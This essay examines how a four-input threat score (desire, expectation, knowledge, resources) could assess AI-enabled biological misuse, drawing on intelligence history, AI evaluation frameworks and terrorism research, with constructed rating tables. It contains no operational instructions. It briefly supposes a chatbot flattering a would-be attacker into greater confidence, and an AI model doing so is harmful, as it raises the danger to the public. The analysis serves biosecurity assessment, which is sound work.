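# Scoring the threat of AI-enabled biological misuse from desire, expectation, knowledge and resources

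## What a threat score is and where the four inputs come from

A threat score is a number that an assessor gives to a person or group to express how much danger they pose. Security and intelligence staff use such scores to decide whom to look at more closely and where to spend a limited budget. One version adds up four ratings:

threat = (desire + expectation) + (knowledge + resources)

Desire is how strongly the actor wants to cause harm, and expectation is how far the actor believes an attempt would succeed. Together they make up intent. Knowledge is the information and practical skill the actor has or can get, and resources are the actor's money, people, time, equipment and materials. These two make up capability. When the formula is applied to biological attack, each input concerns harming people by biological means. An AI system that explains science to anybody who asks might change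 some of these inputs and leave the others unchanged.

Hank Prunckun set out the formula in *Counterintelligence Theory and Practice* (2012; p. 69 in the 2019 second edition) for people who protect an organisation's secrets from spies. O'Connor, who reviewed the second edition for the London School of Economics, writes that the subject has many books but little theory, and credits Prunckun with trying to supply some. Prunckun says the same analyses can be used for problems other than protecting secrets, and he illustrates threat profiling with an invented terrorist group. But he argues for the four inputs from definitions and, where he introduces them, reports no trial of the formula on past cases, so anyone who applies it to biology has a sensible checklist with no track record.

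In Prunckun's procedure, the investigator first lists the groups that might do harm, such as former employees or domestic terrorists, and looks for evidence of each input in each group. Under this procedure, a group with evidence of only one or two inputs poses no threat. A group with three goes on a watch list, and a group with all four justifies a closer look. The investigator then rates each input from 1 (negligible) to 5 (acute), so the total can range from 4 to 20. In Prunckun's worked example, former employees of a pharmaceutical company get 2 for desire, 1 for expectation, 4 for knowledge and 4 for resources. Their total of 11 falls in the "medium" band, but the total alone doesn't show that they could do a good deal of damage and have little desire to do it.

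Prunckun puts skill under resources, next to materials. An assessor applying the formula to AI should count skill as knowledge instead, and keep resources for money, people, time and physical things. An AI system that teaches affects skill far more directly than money or equipment, so this change makes the system's effect easier to see. How much practical skill people can learn from a screen is a separate and harder question.

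### Threat and risk

Prunckun distinguishes threat from risk, though the two words mean much the same thing in everyday speech. He describes a threat as one person's resolve to harm another, which requires an actor with both intent and capability. He treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence. He uses "hazard" for floods, storms and accidents, which nobody intends.

A threat score does not measure how much harm an attack would do. Suppose two groups rate 3 on every input, so both score 12. One plans an attack that could make a few dozen people ill, and the other plans one that could kill thousands. They pose very different risks despite having the same threat score. The score is not a probability either, so 12 out of 20 does not mean a 60 per cent chance that an attack will happen or succeed. Success also depends on factors outside the actor, such as how good the defences are.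 Prunckun leaves the harm and these outside factors to two later steps, a vulnerability analysis and a risk analysis.

Under Prunckun's definition, only humans, or organisations that humans direct, can pose a threat. On that reading, an AI system never gets its own score and only changes the ratings of whoever uses it. That works well enough for misuse, but the formula can't score an AI system that does harm without anybody wanting it to.

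*Threat and Risk* (Strachan-Morris, 2012), an article in the journal *Intelligence and National Security*, explains how the two words differ and why the difference matters. Official usage is still loose. Prunckun notes that some agencies use "threat" when they mean risk or hazard. Police in England and Wales have used "threat, harm and risk" as a stock phrase for setting priorities since about 2010. *The policing zeitgeist of 'threat', 'harm' and 'risk' in England and Wales* (Bielak, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 articles and reports, and 33 police forces' replies to freedom-of-information requests. One force wrote back to ask what the researchers meant by the words. The College of Policing, which sets standards for the service, promotes tools that require officers to weigh all three, but the review found no single authoritative definition from the College and no clear one from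 the Home Office or the Ministry of Justice. Depending on the document, "risk" can mean the likelihood of harm, the probability that someone will reoffend, both at once, or a danger to the police organisation itself.

The confusion in policing may take a different form in biosecurity, but it is still reason enough to check how each organization defines "high threat" before comparing their ratings.

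### From two factors to four

The division into intent and capability is much older than Prunckun's book. Its best-known statement is an equation that the political scientist J. David Singer published in 1958:

threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was writing about Cold War disarmament. According to *The origin of threat assessment* (Greenhough, 2016), the equation implies that a country can stop looking threatening by losing either its military capability or the intent to use it. Singer concluded that states should hand their weapons over to the United Nations, but the idea did not gain support. In Greenhough's account, the Cold War threat eventually went to zero because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, even though the weapons remained.

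Multiplication matters in this argument because anything times zero is zero. The political scientist Richard Betts made the same point forty years later: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), a doctoral thesis on how intelligence agencies came to think this way, opens with that quotation.

Vandepeer's evidence indicates that agencies were pairing capability with intent before Singer put the idea into print. A British Joint Intelligence Committee paper of 1947 dealt with Soviet "interests, intentions and capabilities", and an American estimate of 1950 had nearly the same title. As early as 1936, a book on combat intelligence weighed capabilities against intentions in its review of the German Second Army at the start of the First World War. The United States' National Security Act of 1947 also defines foreign intelligence as information about the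 "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreigners, and Australian legislation of 1979 uses much the same words. The pairing continued after 1958 in assessments of the Soviet Union, the British government's 2006 account of its terrorism threat levels and a 2007 American estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Greenhough, a former defence analyst, remembers "threat = capability × intent" as an adage widely accepted in the trade.

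Vandepeer is careful about how much to read into this. He does not claim that analysts ever multiplied anything. Capability and intent served them as headings to think under, so the long history speaks for the usefulness of the headings and tells us next to nothing about the arithmetic. (He also thinks the model too simple for terrorists and other non-state actors, a criticism that bears above all on how to rate intent.)

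Singer's equation related a perception to two estimates, because he was describing how one government sees another. By the time Greenhough learned it as an adage, the left-hand side had become just "threat". That wording makes it easy to forget that a threat score is still somebody's estimate from partial information, not a direct measurement of the rival.

Other writers have tried to improve the model by adding factors. Vandepeer finds that they often add opportunity and vulnerability to the original pair. The handbook chapter *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (2009) includes another factor in the multiplication, the adversary's authority to attack a specific target in a particular way. The expanded models resemble the means, motive and opportunity that detectives look for, but Vandepeer points out that detectives mostly use these to find suspects for a crime that has already happened.

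Prunckun instead divided the existing factors. He does not mention Singer where he sets out the formula, so the link between them is an inference from the similar structure of their formulas. Dividing intent into desire and expectation is the more interesting change. Someone who badly wants to do harm but thinks it hopeless will probably not try. If he becomes convinced that it could work, the threat rises even though his desire is the same. An assessor using a single rating for intent could easily miss what had changed.

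Prunckun also departs from Singer by adding the ratings instead of multiplying them. His reason is that multiplying four ratings between 1 and 5 gives results from 1 to 625, a range he thinks is so wide that it would make a rough indicator look exact. Sums stay between 4 and 20, but adding lets a high rating on one input make up for a low one on another.

### Scales that only give an order

Each of the four ratings uses an ordinal scale, which puts levels in order but does not measure how far apart they are. Chilli symbols on a menu work the same way. A dish with two chillies is hotter than a dish with one, but not necessarily twice as hot, and the step from one to two may not equal the step from two to three. Similarly, on Prunckun's scale, a "high" desire, scored 4, is stronger than a "medium" one, scored 3, but the scores don't show how much stronger.

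Two raters may score the same threat differently, and the usual remedy is to describe each level in writing. Prunckun wants a "conditioning statement" for every level, explaining what counts as medium or high, though he admits that his example table has none for intent. Training slides from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, give such descriptions for capability. Level 2, "possible capability", requires very limited evidence of operational capability and confirmation of feasibility. Level 4, "credible capability", requires credible evidence with moderate confirmation. With these descriptions, two raters using the same file have at least a fair chance of choosing the same level.

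The bottom of that scale works less well. Level 1 is labelled "not capable", but its description is "no evidence of operational capability", so a group that hides well gets the same 1 as a group that can do nothing. Prunckun concedes a similar weakness in his own model, which makes no allowance for unknowns. Someone planning a biological attack has good reason to stay unknown, so a low rating needs a note on how hard anyone looked for evidence.

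### Few past attacks, and a new tool

Threat scoring is worth the trouble only because there is no long record of attacks to count. An insurer can price car accidents from past claims, but biological attacks are rare, especially very severe ones, so an assessor can learn little from counting them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a certain kind of attack has not happened in fifty years. That record would be consistent with a true chance of one in a thousand per year. It would also be just about consistent with a chance of one in seventeen, which would still produce fifty years without an attack roughly one time in twenty. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly sixty, and the record doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

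Ratings let the assessor use other kinds of evidence, such as what a group has said in public, whom it has recruited, or what it has tried and failed to do, some of which is visible before any attack. Ratings also expose the reasoning. Prunckun writes that his model does not remove subjectivity, but that investigators who use it have to show how they reached a conclusion and can then defend it. That seems about right. A score makes judgement easier to inspect but adds no information that the assessor did not already have.

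AI makes it necessary to revisit judgements of this sort because the attacks in the historical record were mostly carried out by people without AI. An assessor who decided some years ago that a certain type of actor was willing but unable to attack now has to ask whether that actor is still unable. Of the four inputs, AI most directly affects knowledge and expectation, and the two need not change together.

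Adding the four ratings can raise a person's score more when a chatbot flatters him than when it teaches him something. Suppose a man rates 4 for desire, 2 for expectation, 1 for knowledge and 2 for resources, for a total of 9, and then spends some weeks with a chatbot. If it teaches him something, his knowledge might rise to 2 and his total to 10. If it only flatters him, his expectation might rise to 4 and his total to 11. The flattery would make him more likely to try but no more likely to succeed, and it is debatable whether that makes him a greater threat than learning something would.

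## Deciding what to score: the actor, the scenario and the comparison without AI

Before rating the man with the chatbot, an assessor has to decide several details that the formula doesn't specify. The man might be a schoolteacher or a microbiologist, and he might hope to make a roomful of people ill or to start an epidemic. The chatbot might refuse dangerous questions or answer them, and he might have a month or five years. Two assessors who assume different details could give him totals several points apart while both using Prunckun's scale correctly.

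Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that anyone who tests an AI system for misuse should write down who the imagined attacker is before the test begins, just as medical researchers fix their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise, testers can easily look at the results first and then pick an attacker who makes them seem reassuring. Zhang also draws a warning from finance, where six major agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record each chose what to measure. The correlations between their ratings ran from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and differences in what they chose to measure accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence.

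### The actor

Prunckun reserves threats for people and organisations, so the row on the scoresheet has to be for the user of the AI rather than the AI itself. An ordinary chatbot has no plan to attack anybody, so it would get 1 for desire and 1 for expectation. It might get 5 for knowledge and, having no money or laboratory, 1 for resources. The total of 8 does not describe any person or organisation. Worse, Prunckun's rule about missing inputs would take the chatbot off the list however much it helped a user who rates 5 for desire. The assessor could raise the chatbot's desire rating because some of its users are malicious, but that would attribute the users' intent to the tool.

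Assessors can choose from several published lists of actors. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an evaluation of 18 AI models, takes four types from earlier work on AI and biological misuse. Novices have less than an undergraduate's knowledge of biology and only basic equipment at home. Highly skilled individuals have postdoctoral expertise in one field but limited access to facilities. The third type is a group with tens of researchers, who might be able to use a university laboratory, and the fourth is a group with hundreds of researchers and the facilities of a biotechnology company. The list omits states, though other lists include them.

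The choice of actor matters because the same AI system helps different people in different ways. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue that researchers should estimate uplift separately for each kind of user. On their account, a lone actor mainly gains information and help with problems, but still lacks practical skill. An organised group can do more with the same information because its members pool their skills and equipment. A state starts from a high level and so gains relatively less, but even a small improvement could matter a good deal when it has specialists and advanced laboratories to use it. Insiders are hard to score on skill alone, because their legitimate access to a laboratory lets them bypass checks that would stop an outsider with the same training.

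A label such as "expert" or "well-resourced" isn't enough to define an actor, but Zhang found that several AI companies' safety policies offer little more. Zhang proposes describing each actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. In the four-input formula, the first two fit under knowledge and the other four under resources, but none of them covers intent.

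That gap is understandable when the actor is hypothetical, but it is a problem for a four-input score. Evidence of desire comes from what a particular person or group has said and done, and novices as a class have no such record. An assessor who scores a type of actor therefore has to assume its desire, for instance by specifying a novice who is determined to cause harm. Every type then gets the same high rating for desire, and totals differ only because of the other three inputs. Such a score can indicate how dangerous a person of this kind would be, but not whether any such person exists. When there is evidence about a known group, its desire rating is informative, so assessors shouldn't rank known groups and hypothetical types in one table.

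### The attack, the AI system and the period

Each kind of attack needs its own row, even when the actor is the same, because capability depends on the attack and desire can too. A trained biologist might score 4 for knowledge if the attack requires acquiring an existing agent and 2 if it requires producing a new one. Somebody who is willing to make a few dozen people ill may be horrified at the thought of killing thousands.

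LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024), in *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, relate four types of actor to goals of increasing difficulty. Their report comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the United States government. The actors are an untrained "dabbler", a terrorist group, a disgruntled graduate student and a state. For dabblers and terrorists they consider only existing agents, which chatbots might help them obtain. They discuss more ambitious goals for the graduate student and the state, who could use specialised biological software. Their analysis covers obtaining and producing an agent but not releasing it, so an actor who looks capable in their table may still lack what an attack requires.

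The AI system needs as much description as the actor. In discussions that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised, several participants stressed that general-purpose systems bring biological knowledge to a wider range of users, possibly including malicious ones. Others were more concerned that specialised design tools may raise the limit of what sophisticated actors can do. A single row labelled "with AI" would combine these two effects. A given actor also may not be able to use a tool that exists. LaLonde and colleagues report that MITRE's own computational biologists spent up to 80 hours installing some of the specialised tools, and a dabbler would probably never manage to install them.

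The description should also include safeguards. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can update its filters, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Zhang points out that it can do none of this once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anybody can then run a copy. The same actor could therefore warrant different ratings with two systems that contain identical knowledge of biology. A rating made for a chatbot in March may also be wrong by June if the company has changed the filters.

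"Period" covers both how long the actor has and how long the rating stays valid. The actor's time counts as a resource, so a plan with a one-month deadline should be rated differently from one with no deadline. LaLonde and colleagues recommend repeating their analysis at least once a year, and their own findings suggest that this is not too often. In 2023 they put technical questions to Google's chatbot Bard and judged that its answers would save a user a few hours at most compared with ordinary web searches. Less than two years later, Shanghai AI Lab tested models on finding deliberate mistakes in written laboratory procedures. The best model got 45.1 per cent of the cases right, against 38.4 per cent for human experts. These are different measurements, and neither shows that anyone could carry out an attack, but an assessor who still relied on the first in 2025 would have had a badly outdated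 picture of what chatbots could do.

### Scoring each actor twice

The table below is a constructed example that assumes a complete specification. It covers two actors with the same purpose, the same chatbot and six months to work. Each is scored twice, once with only a search engine and once with the chatbot as well.

| Constructed example | Desire | Expectation | Knowledge | Resources | Total |
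|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, search engine only | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Same novice, with chatbot | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Trained biologist, search engine only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Same biologist, with chatbot | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

The biologist poses the greater threat with or without the chatbot, and the chatbot adds nothing to that threat. Police deciding whom to watch should look at the total scores and start with the biologist. A company deciding whether its chatbot needs stronger safeguards should look at how much the chatbot raises each actor's score, which is more for the novice. If the assessor had scored the actors only with the chatbot, the company could easily have concluded that biologists were its main problem.

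CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, followed the same order in an analysis of AI tools as they stood in autumn 2023. It first asked what biological threats exist without AI, for users with and without scientific knowledge, and then what AI tools change. This order is useful because it makes the assessor acknowledge how much a person could already do with a library and a search engine.

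The score can miss real uplift, especially for people who already rate highly. The chatbot might save the biologist two months of work and still produce a difference of zero, because a five-level scale registers only changes big enough to cross from one level to the next. A rise in the total also doesn't always mean uplift, since one of the novice's two extra points comes from expectation, which flattery alone could raise.

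"Without AI" is also becoming harder to define. When chatbots were new, the natural comparison was an internet search. Now a developer about to release a model may prefer to compare it with models people can already use, reasoning, reasonably enough, that it is responsible only for the danger its model adds. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The choice of baseline can determine the result. If five successive models each help the novice by a little less than one level, and every developer compares its model with the one before, none of them need report any change, though comparing the fifth model with a plain search engine would show a rise of several levels. An assessor can avoid this by keeping one fixed comparison without AI and adding the comparison with existing models as a second figure.

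### Walsh's paired scenarios

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, turns the comparison with and without AI into a method for assessing risk, so he counts harm as well as the chance of success. He describes each possible attack by three things: a scenario S, its probability P and its consequence C. He then gives every scenario a partner in which the only change is that the actor uses AI:

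without AI: (S, P, C)

with AI: (Sa, Pa, Ca)

AI raises the risk if it increases either the probability or the consequence and the other doesn't fall by enough to cancel the increase. If risk is probability times consequence, this means Pa × Ca must be greater than P × C, where Pa and Ca are the values with AI. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success but leads the actor to choose an attack that would do a third less harm. The risk still goes up by a third, since 2 × 2/3 is about 1.33.

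Walsh breaks each scenario into five steps, from the idea to the release, and gives every step its own probability of success. When he later puts illustrative numbers on a pair of scenarios to estimate expected deaths, he multiplies the five probabilities. The effect of AI therefore depends on which step it helps with, and help with a step that was already likely to succeed adds little. With invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the overall chance of success is about 3.6 per cent. If AI makes the first step certain, the overall chance rises only to about 4.1 per cent. If it raises the fourth step from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance doubles to about 7.3 per cent.

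His example concerns a fairly knowledgeable person acting alone, who has a fixed amount of time to work out how to acquire something he needs. In one scenario he uses a search engine, and in the other he also has a chatbot. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the pair has four possible results. The two in which the chatbot makes no difference cancel out, so only the two mixed results affect the comparison. In an invented group of 100 such people, ten succeed either way, five succeed only with the chatbot, two succeed only without it because it misleads them, and 83 fail either way. The chance of success is then 12 per cent without the chatbot and 15 per cent with it.

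No one has those numbers for the real case. Walsh thinks it is reasonable to assume that the chatbot raises the chance of success, because chatbots make information that is already online easier to find. But he says a risk manager who doesn't know the size of the increase will struggle to judge whether it is meaningful or acceptable. Not knowing the size also makes the added risk harder to weigh against the technology's benefits.

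Even this small example depends on how the AI system is described. In the earlier version of the paper, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), the lone actor uses a "non-aligned" chatbot, presumably one without training to refuse harmful requests. In the June 2024 version, he just uses a chatbot. The two chatbots might not give him the same help.

Walsh's pairs are fair only if both sides get the same chances, and he shows how easily ordinary biological research can fail to do this. One team reported that a machine-learning method gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one. The team had needed more than a year to develop the machine-learning method, and Walsh suggests that a better comparison would give the traditional method the same development time. The version that did best on the team's first task also did worst on the second, although the two tasks were very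 similar. An assessor who scores an actor with and without AI should likewise count the time spent learning to use the AI system as part of the actor's six months.

Walsh assumes that both scenarios in a pair have the same steps, because in 2024 AI tools could not reliably replace a step or make one unnecessary. This assumption needs checking again, since Chan and colleagues describe newer systems that plan experiments and direct laboratory robots. If such a system does a whole step by itself, the two scenarios no longer match step for step, and the assessor has to compare their overall chances instead.

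Walsh also recommends assuming, until proven otherwise, that an attack with AI would do no more harm than the matching attack without it. He argues that traditional methods could in theory arrive at anything an AI tool might design, given enough rounds of work. But few actors have unlimited rounds, and if AI lets someone do in a year what would otherwise have taken twenty, the practical danger is much greater. Walsh's assumption is still workable, because the assessor can record this change as a higher probability of the same scenario. To do so, the assessor would have to list the more harmful scenario from the start, with a very low probability in the column without AI.

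Walsh first defines P as the probability that a scenario occurs, and then treats it as the probability that someone who follows the plan will succeed, which assumes that someone attempts it. This leaves the role of intent unclear. His pairs can help an assessor rate capability with and without AI, but the assessor still needs evidence about who wants to attack and who expects an attack to work.

### Rating the stages instead of the actor

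In the earlier version, Walsh tries words instead of numbers because the probabilities are unknown. He divides an attack into six stages and rates each one low, medium or high for the time, cost, knowledge and resources it demands and for the safeguards against it. A final rating gives the chance of completing the stage.

Walsh rates the opening stages, in which the actor forms the intention, plans and gathers data, as low on nearly all five counts, with a high chance of success. He rates producing and testing as high on all five, with a low chance of success. Releasing takes little time but has high demands on cost and knowledge, and its chance of success is medium. He calls these ratings notional, so they shouldn't be quoted as findings, but they show how to use the table. AI can't do much to raise a chance of success that is already high, so the worrying changes would be from low to medium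 or high in producing and testing, or from medium to high in releasing.

The columns in Walsh's table overlap with the four inputs in Prunckun's formula, but Walsh rates what a stage demands and Prunckun rates what an actor has. The two ratings are more useful together than either is alone. An actor who rates 3 for knowledge may know more than enough for planning but far too little for producing, and the comparison for producing decides whether the attack is feasible. Time, cost and resources in Walsh's table all count as resources in the formula. Safeguards are external to the actor, and no column covers desire or expectation.

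The labels don't resolve the risk manager's difficulty. Walsh says that because nobody knows the magnitude of the risk, experts have to decide for themselves what low, medium and high mean. A move from low to medium might mean that the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. The table shows where AI might matter, but not whether the change is large enough to act on. Walsh concludes that it may be better to treat an AI tool's capability as a clearly stated assumption, or to settle for relative levels of concern. This advice also suits a threat score, which can't give the magnitude of the risk either.

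### Three designs with other inputs

Other teams have chosen to rate different things. LaLonde and colleagues focus on the tool, and propose that experts with different backgrounds answer questions under eight headings, including who can get access to the tool, how much training it takes to use, how accurate it is, and whether it connects directly to laboratory equipment. These are good questions for judging how much a tool could change an actor's knowledge or resources, but none of them concerns what the actor wants.

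Their report covers actors in a table of types and goals, which is a little careless about intent. It uses the same kind of cell for cases in which current AI tools would be of little practical use and cases in which the actor has no interest in the goal. The difference matters because an actor's interest could change at any time, even if the tools don't improve. A score with separate inputs for desire, expectation, knowledge and resources would distinguish the two cases.

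Shanghai AI Lab follows a framework that it wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. The framework has three parts. For biology, "environment" confusingly covers the four types of actor, and "threat source" covers three kinds of scenario: making known agents easier to obtain, making them more harmful, and developing new ones. "Capability" covers the AI model's expert scientific reasoning and its ability to help with practical laboratory problems. The researchers then place each model in a green, yellow or red zone, from manageable risk to risk that should stop development or release. In July 2025 they could not rule out that most of the models they tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

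This is the most complete specification of the three, but the measurements leave most of it out. The researchers acknowledge that comparing people working with and without AI would be the most direct approach, but they use automated test questions instead. A model gets the same score whoever is supposed to be using it. The difference between a novice and a large research group is reflected only in experts' hypotheses about who would benefit, which the tests don't check.

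Chan and colleagues start from ten kinds of AI capability and put each in a tier from low to high, based on its potential for misuse, its accessibility and the consequence of misuse. Including consequence makes a tier closer to a measure of risk than of threat. They describe the tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated quantitative scoring system, and give no formula for combining the three factors. They also say that context can change a tier. Protein design, for example, is moderate in isolation but becomes more serious when the user is an insider or when an AI system can carry out the work by itself. A tier assigned without specifying the user may therefore need to change once the user is known.

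| Design | What it rates | Actor | Intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde and colleagues | AI tools, by questions under eight headings | Four types, from dabbler to state | Described, not rated | Written judgements |
| Shanghai AI Lab | AI models, by test scores | Four types, by skill and facilities | Assumed | Green, yellow or red zone |
| Chan and colleagues | Ten AI capabilities, by misuse potential, accessibility and consequence | Can change the tier | Not rated | Tier from low to high |

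All three concentrate on what AI can do, which researchers can test without access to terrorists. Prunckun's formula adds desire and expectation. Scoring these would improve an assessment if assessors had good evidence for them, but would add no information if they entered the same guess for every actor.

Nobody seems to have published an application of the four-input formula to AI and biology. One search of a preprint archive and one of the wider web, both for the four inputs by name, found none, so there are no ratings or bands to report. Two searches aren't enough to rule one out, and an intelligence agency that had made such a matrix would have little reason to publish it. The closest work they found is *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), a proposal for quantifying the danger that publicly available chatbots will help non-state actors. Monte Carlo methods repeat a calculation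 many times with randomly drawn inputs to see how much the answer varies. The proposal divides an attack into researching, procuring, building and deploying. It identifies two main barriers, getting the knowledge and turning it into something physical, both of which concern capability. An assessor who wants a score that also includes intent will have to write the level descriptions and choose the bands without a published model to copy.

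## Rating intent: desire and expectation

Testing an AI model doesn't show what its users want or how confident they are, so evidence for desire and expectation has to come from elsewhere. AI developers' safety policies contain little of it. Zhang collected the descriptions of possible attackers in twelve developers' policies, and about the only words in them that bear on intent are "malicious", "determined" and "terrorists", which wouldn't help an assessor choose between a 2 and a 4.

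Prunckun calls one of the four inputs "expectation (or ability)", but the two can differ, because a person can be sure of success and wrong. Expectation should cover only the person's belief that they will succeed. Actual ability belongs under knowledge and resources, and an assessor who also includes it in expectation will count it twice.

### Evidence of desire

An actor's statements are usually the easiest evidence to get. Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a "religious duty", and analysts took him to be speaking for al-Qaeda as a whole. But threats take little effort to make. *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use* (Cronin, 2003), a report for the United States Congress, cites a count of 603 hoaxes in 2001, the year of the anthrax letters, compared with 25 actual chemical or biological incidents. An assessor who gave every threatening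 letter a high rating for desire would have been wrong most of the time.

Planning is better evidence because the planner has to put effort or money into it. In Operation Crevice, a British investigation of a planned bombing, one man bought a large quantity of explosive material and kept it in a London storage unit. According to Vandepeer, once police had confirmed what the material was, it counted as evidence of intent as well as capability. Prosecutors still relied on recordings of the group's conversations as well. A purchase would be weaker evidence of intent in a biological case, since much of the equipment has ordinary uses.

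Ideology is harder to use. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, an Intel paper (Casey, 2015), separates two meanings of "motivation": cause, which is why somebody acts, and drive, which is how intensely. Ideology is evidence of cause, but a desire rating should measure drive. Thousands of people may share an ideology that only one of them would kill for. Casey's team assumes that every attacker has a high drive, because anyone less keen would hardly deserve attention. That assumption works for a company planning its defences, but it would make a desire rating pointless because every attacker would score high.

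Casey's team was also surprised by how important it was to distinguish an organisation's motives from those of the people working for it. Casey suggests this may explain why earlier attempts to assign motives to organisations did not predict their attacks. In a biological case, a leader might want an epidemic while the only member with laboratory training mostly wants to belong. If the plan depends on that member, his desire needs its own rating.

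Earlier violence shows that an actor is willing to hurt people, though not necessarily with biological weapons or on a mass scale. An article from the United States National Defense University (NDU Press, 2018) points out that non-state actors are far more likely to plan small chemical, biological or radiological attacks than ones that would count as mass destruction. Even a previous biological attack therefore needn't show a desire to kill thousands. This kind of evidence also goes out of date. Vandepeer quotes Australian intelligence reports from 2003 and 2004 that cited recent bombings as proof of al-Qaeda's continuing intent. The bombings proved that some members had the intent at the time, but it was only an assumption that the group still had it.

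Some assessors infer desire from an actor's interests instead. In an example about an American oil company, the SANS training slides rate intent at 4 or higher, quoting a report on Iranian hackers that mentions Iran's wish to expand its petrochemical production. That inference may be fair for spying by hackers who already target energy companies, but it would work poorly for biological attack, because nearly every political group has enemies and would gain something if they suffered.

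### Why so few groups have tried

Most terrorist groups have avoided chemical and biological weapons. Cronin attributes this partly to fear of alienating their supporters and partly to a lack of technical expertise. Such weapons can also hurt the people who handle them. Cronin argues that willingness to die in an explosion doesn't imply willingness to die slowly of smallpox, so an assessor shouldn't treat a record of suicide bombing as evidence that this risk no longer deters the group. Groups also tend to copy what has worked before, and bombs have a much longer record of success.

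These restraints are weaker for some groups. Militant religious groups may regard their victims as unfit to live, and a group that attacks a distant country has less reason to worry about killing potential supporters. Cronin reports that religious groups made up 2 of the 64 known international terrorist groups in 1980 and 25 of 58 in 1995, though some of the increase may come from changes in classification. But she also argues that more religious terrorism could mean less use of these weapons, because a group that mainly wants to kill as many people as possible will usually find conventional weapons more effective.

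Other researchers also find more than one reason for restraint. Gurr and Cole (2000), in *Strategic and Political Disincentives to Using NBC Weapons*, treat the rarity of nuclear, biological and chemical terrorism as an anomaly and examine what might deter terrorists. James Forest, a former director of terrorism studies at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, attributes this rarity to both practical and strategic constraints, and warns that forecasts must allow for changes in both. *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which compares al-Qaeda and Islamic State, proposes that use depends on material, technical capability and leadership, of which only leadership has much to do with desire.

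A group that never wanted a biological weapon leaves the same empty record as one that wanted a weapon but thought it hopeless, so an assessor will struggle to tell them apart. A chatbot that explains biology changes little if most groups have held back because they feared losing supporters. But if they held back because the work seemed too difficult, a chatbot that makes it easier, or merely makes it look easier, weakens their main restraint. Cronin ranks technical difficulty as the most important reason, which supports the second, more worrying explanation. However, she was writing in 2003, mostly about organised groups, and the fear of losing supporters does not restrain a person acting alone.

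### From evidence to a level of desire

Restraints should affect the rating directly. Cyber Prep, MITRE's scheme for grading cyber attackers, defines intent by the outcomes an adversary seeks, the consequences it wants to avoid and the strength of its purpose. *Terrorist Threat Analysis* likewise stresses the influence of an adversary's culture and constituencies. Prunckun suggests force field analysis as one way to weigh evidence, which involves listing what pushes the actor towards an attack beside what holds it back. He also insists that investigators weigh all the information, not just the part that supports their view.

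The table below is a constructed example, and nobody has tested its wording.

| Level (constructed) | Evidence of desire to harm people by biological means |
|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | A proper search found no hostility, or the actor has consistently rejected such harm |
| 2 Minimum | The actor approves of violence, but no evidence connects this to biological means |
| 3 Medium | Credible evidence of interest in biological harm, but no costly step towards it, or a strong restraint still in place |
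| 4 High | Interest confirmed by independent sources, at least one costly step, and restraints that appear weak |
| 5 Acute | A settled decision to carry out a biological attack, with continued effort despite setbacks or objections |

Suppose the leader of a group has said twice that he would welcome an epidemic. A former member reports that the leadership discussed biological weapons but dropped the idea because supporters would leave. The report is consistent with the speeches, but the group has taken no step that required sacrifice, and fear of losing supporters still strongly restrains it, so its desire is rated 3. The assessor should write the restraint beside the number, because the group's desire may rise if it breaks with its supporters, or moves abroad and stops needing them, even if the leader makes no more speeches.

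Level 1 requires a search, unlike the lowest level of the SANS capability scale. If nobody has looked, the assessor should leave desire unrated.

### What the actor believes would happen

Expectation consists of at least three beliefs, namely that the actor is competent, that the weapon will work, and that the actor can escape detection. How long they need to escape detection depends on which consequences they would accept. Somebody who expects to die or doesn't mind prison only needs to believe they can avoid discovery until the attack, while somebody who wants to return to normal life has to believe that nobody will ever trace the attack to them.

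Plans are good evidence of all three, because people seldom spend their savings on something they think will fail. Repeated requests for reassurance suggest doubt. Boasts to possible recruits are weak evidence, because a recruiter has good reason to sound confident.

Many groups may have had low expectations of the weapon itself. Lowther, in *Terrorism and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, argues that terrorists are rational actors who know the limitations of such weapons and therefore find them less attractive than people often suppose. The record that Cronin cites would give them grounds for this, since the largest death toll from a single chemical or biological attack was 19, and 96 per cent of attacks killed or injured three people or fewer. If Lowther is right, low expectation also reduces desire, which makes it harder to treat the two ratings as independent.

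The assessor uses the next table, also constructed, to rate each of the three beliefs separately. The lowest level becomes the rating for expectation, because one serious doubt may be enough to stop an attempt.

| Level (constructed) | Evidence of what the actor believes |
|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | The actor thinks it impossible, or gave up a plan for that reason |
| 2 Minimum | The actor has serious doubts and knows of no way to resolve them |
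| 3 Medium | The actor thinks it might work and is still looking for reassurance |
| 4 High | The actor's plans assume that it will work, with doubts only about details |
| 5 Acute | The actor treats it as certain and has committed money or people on that basis |

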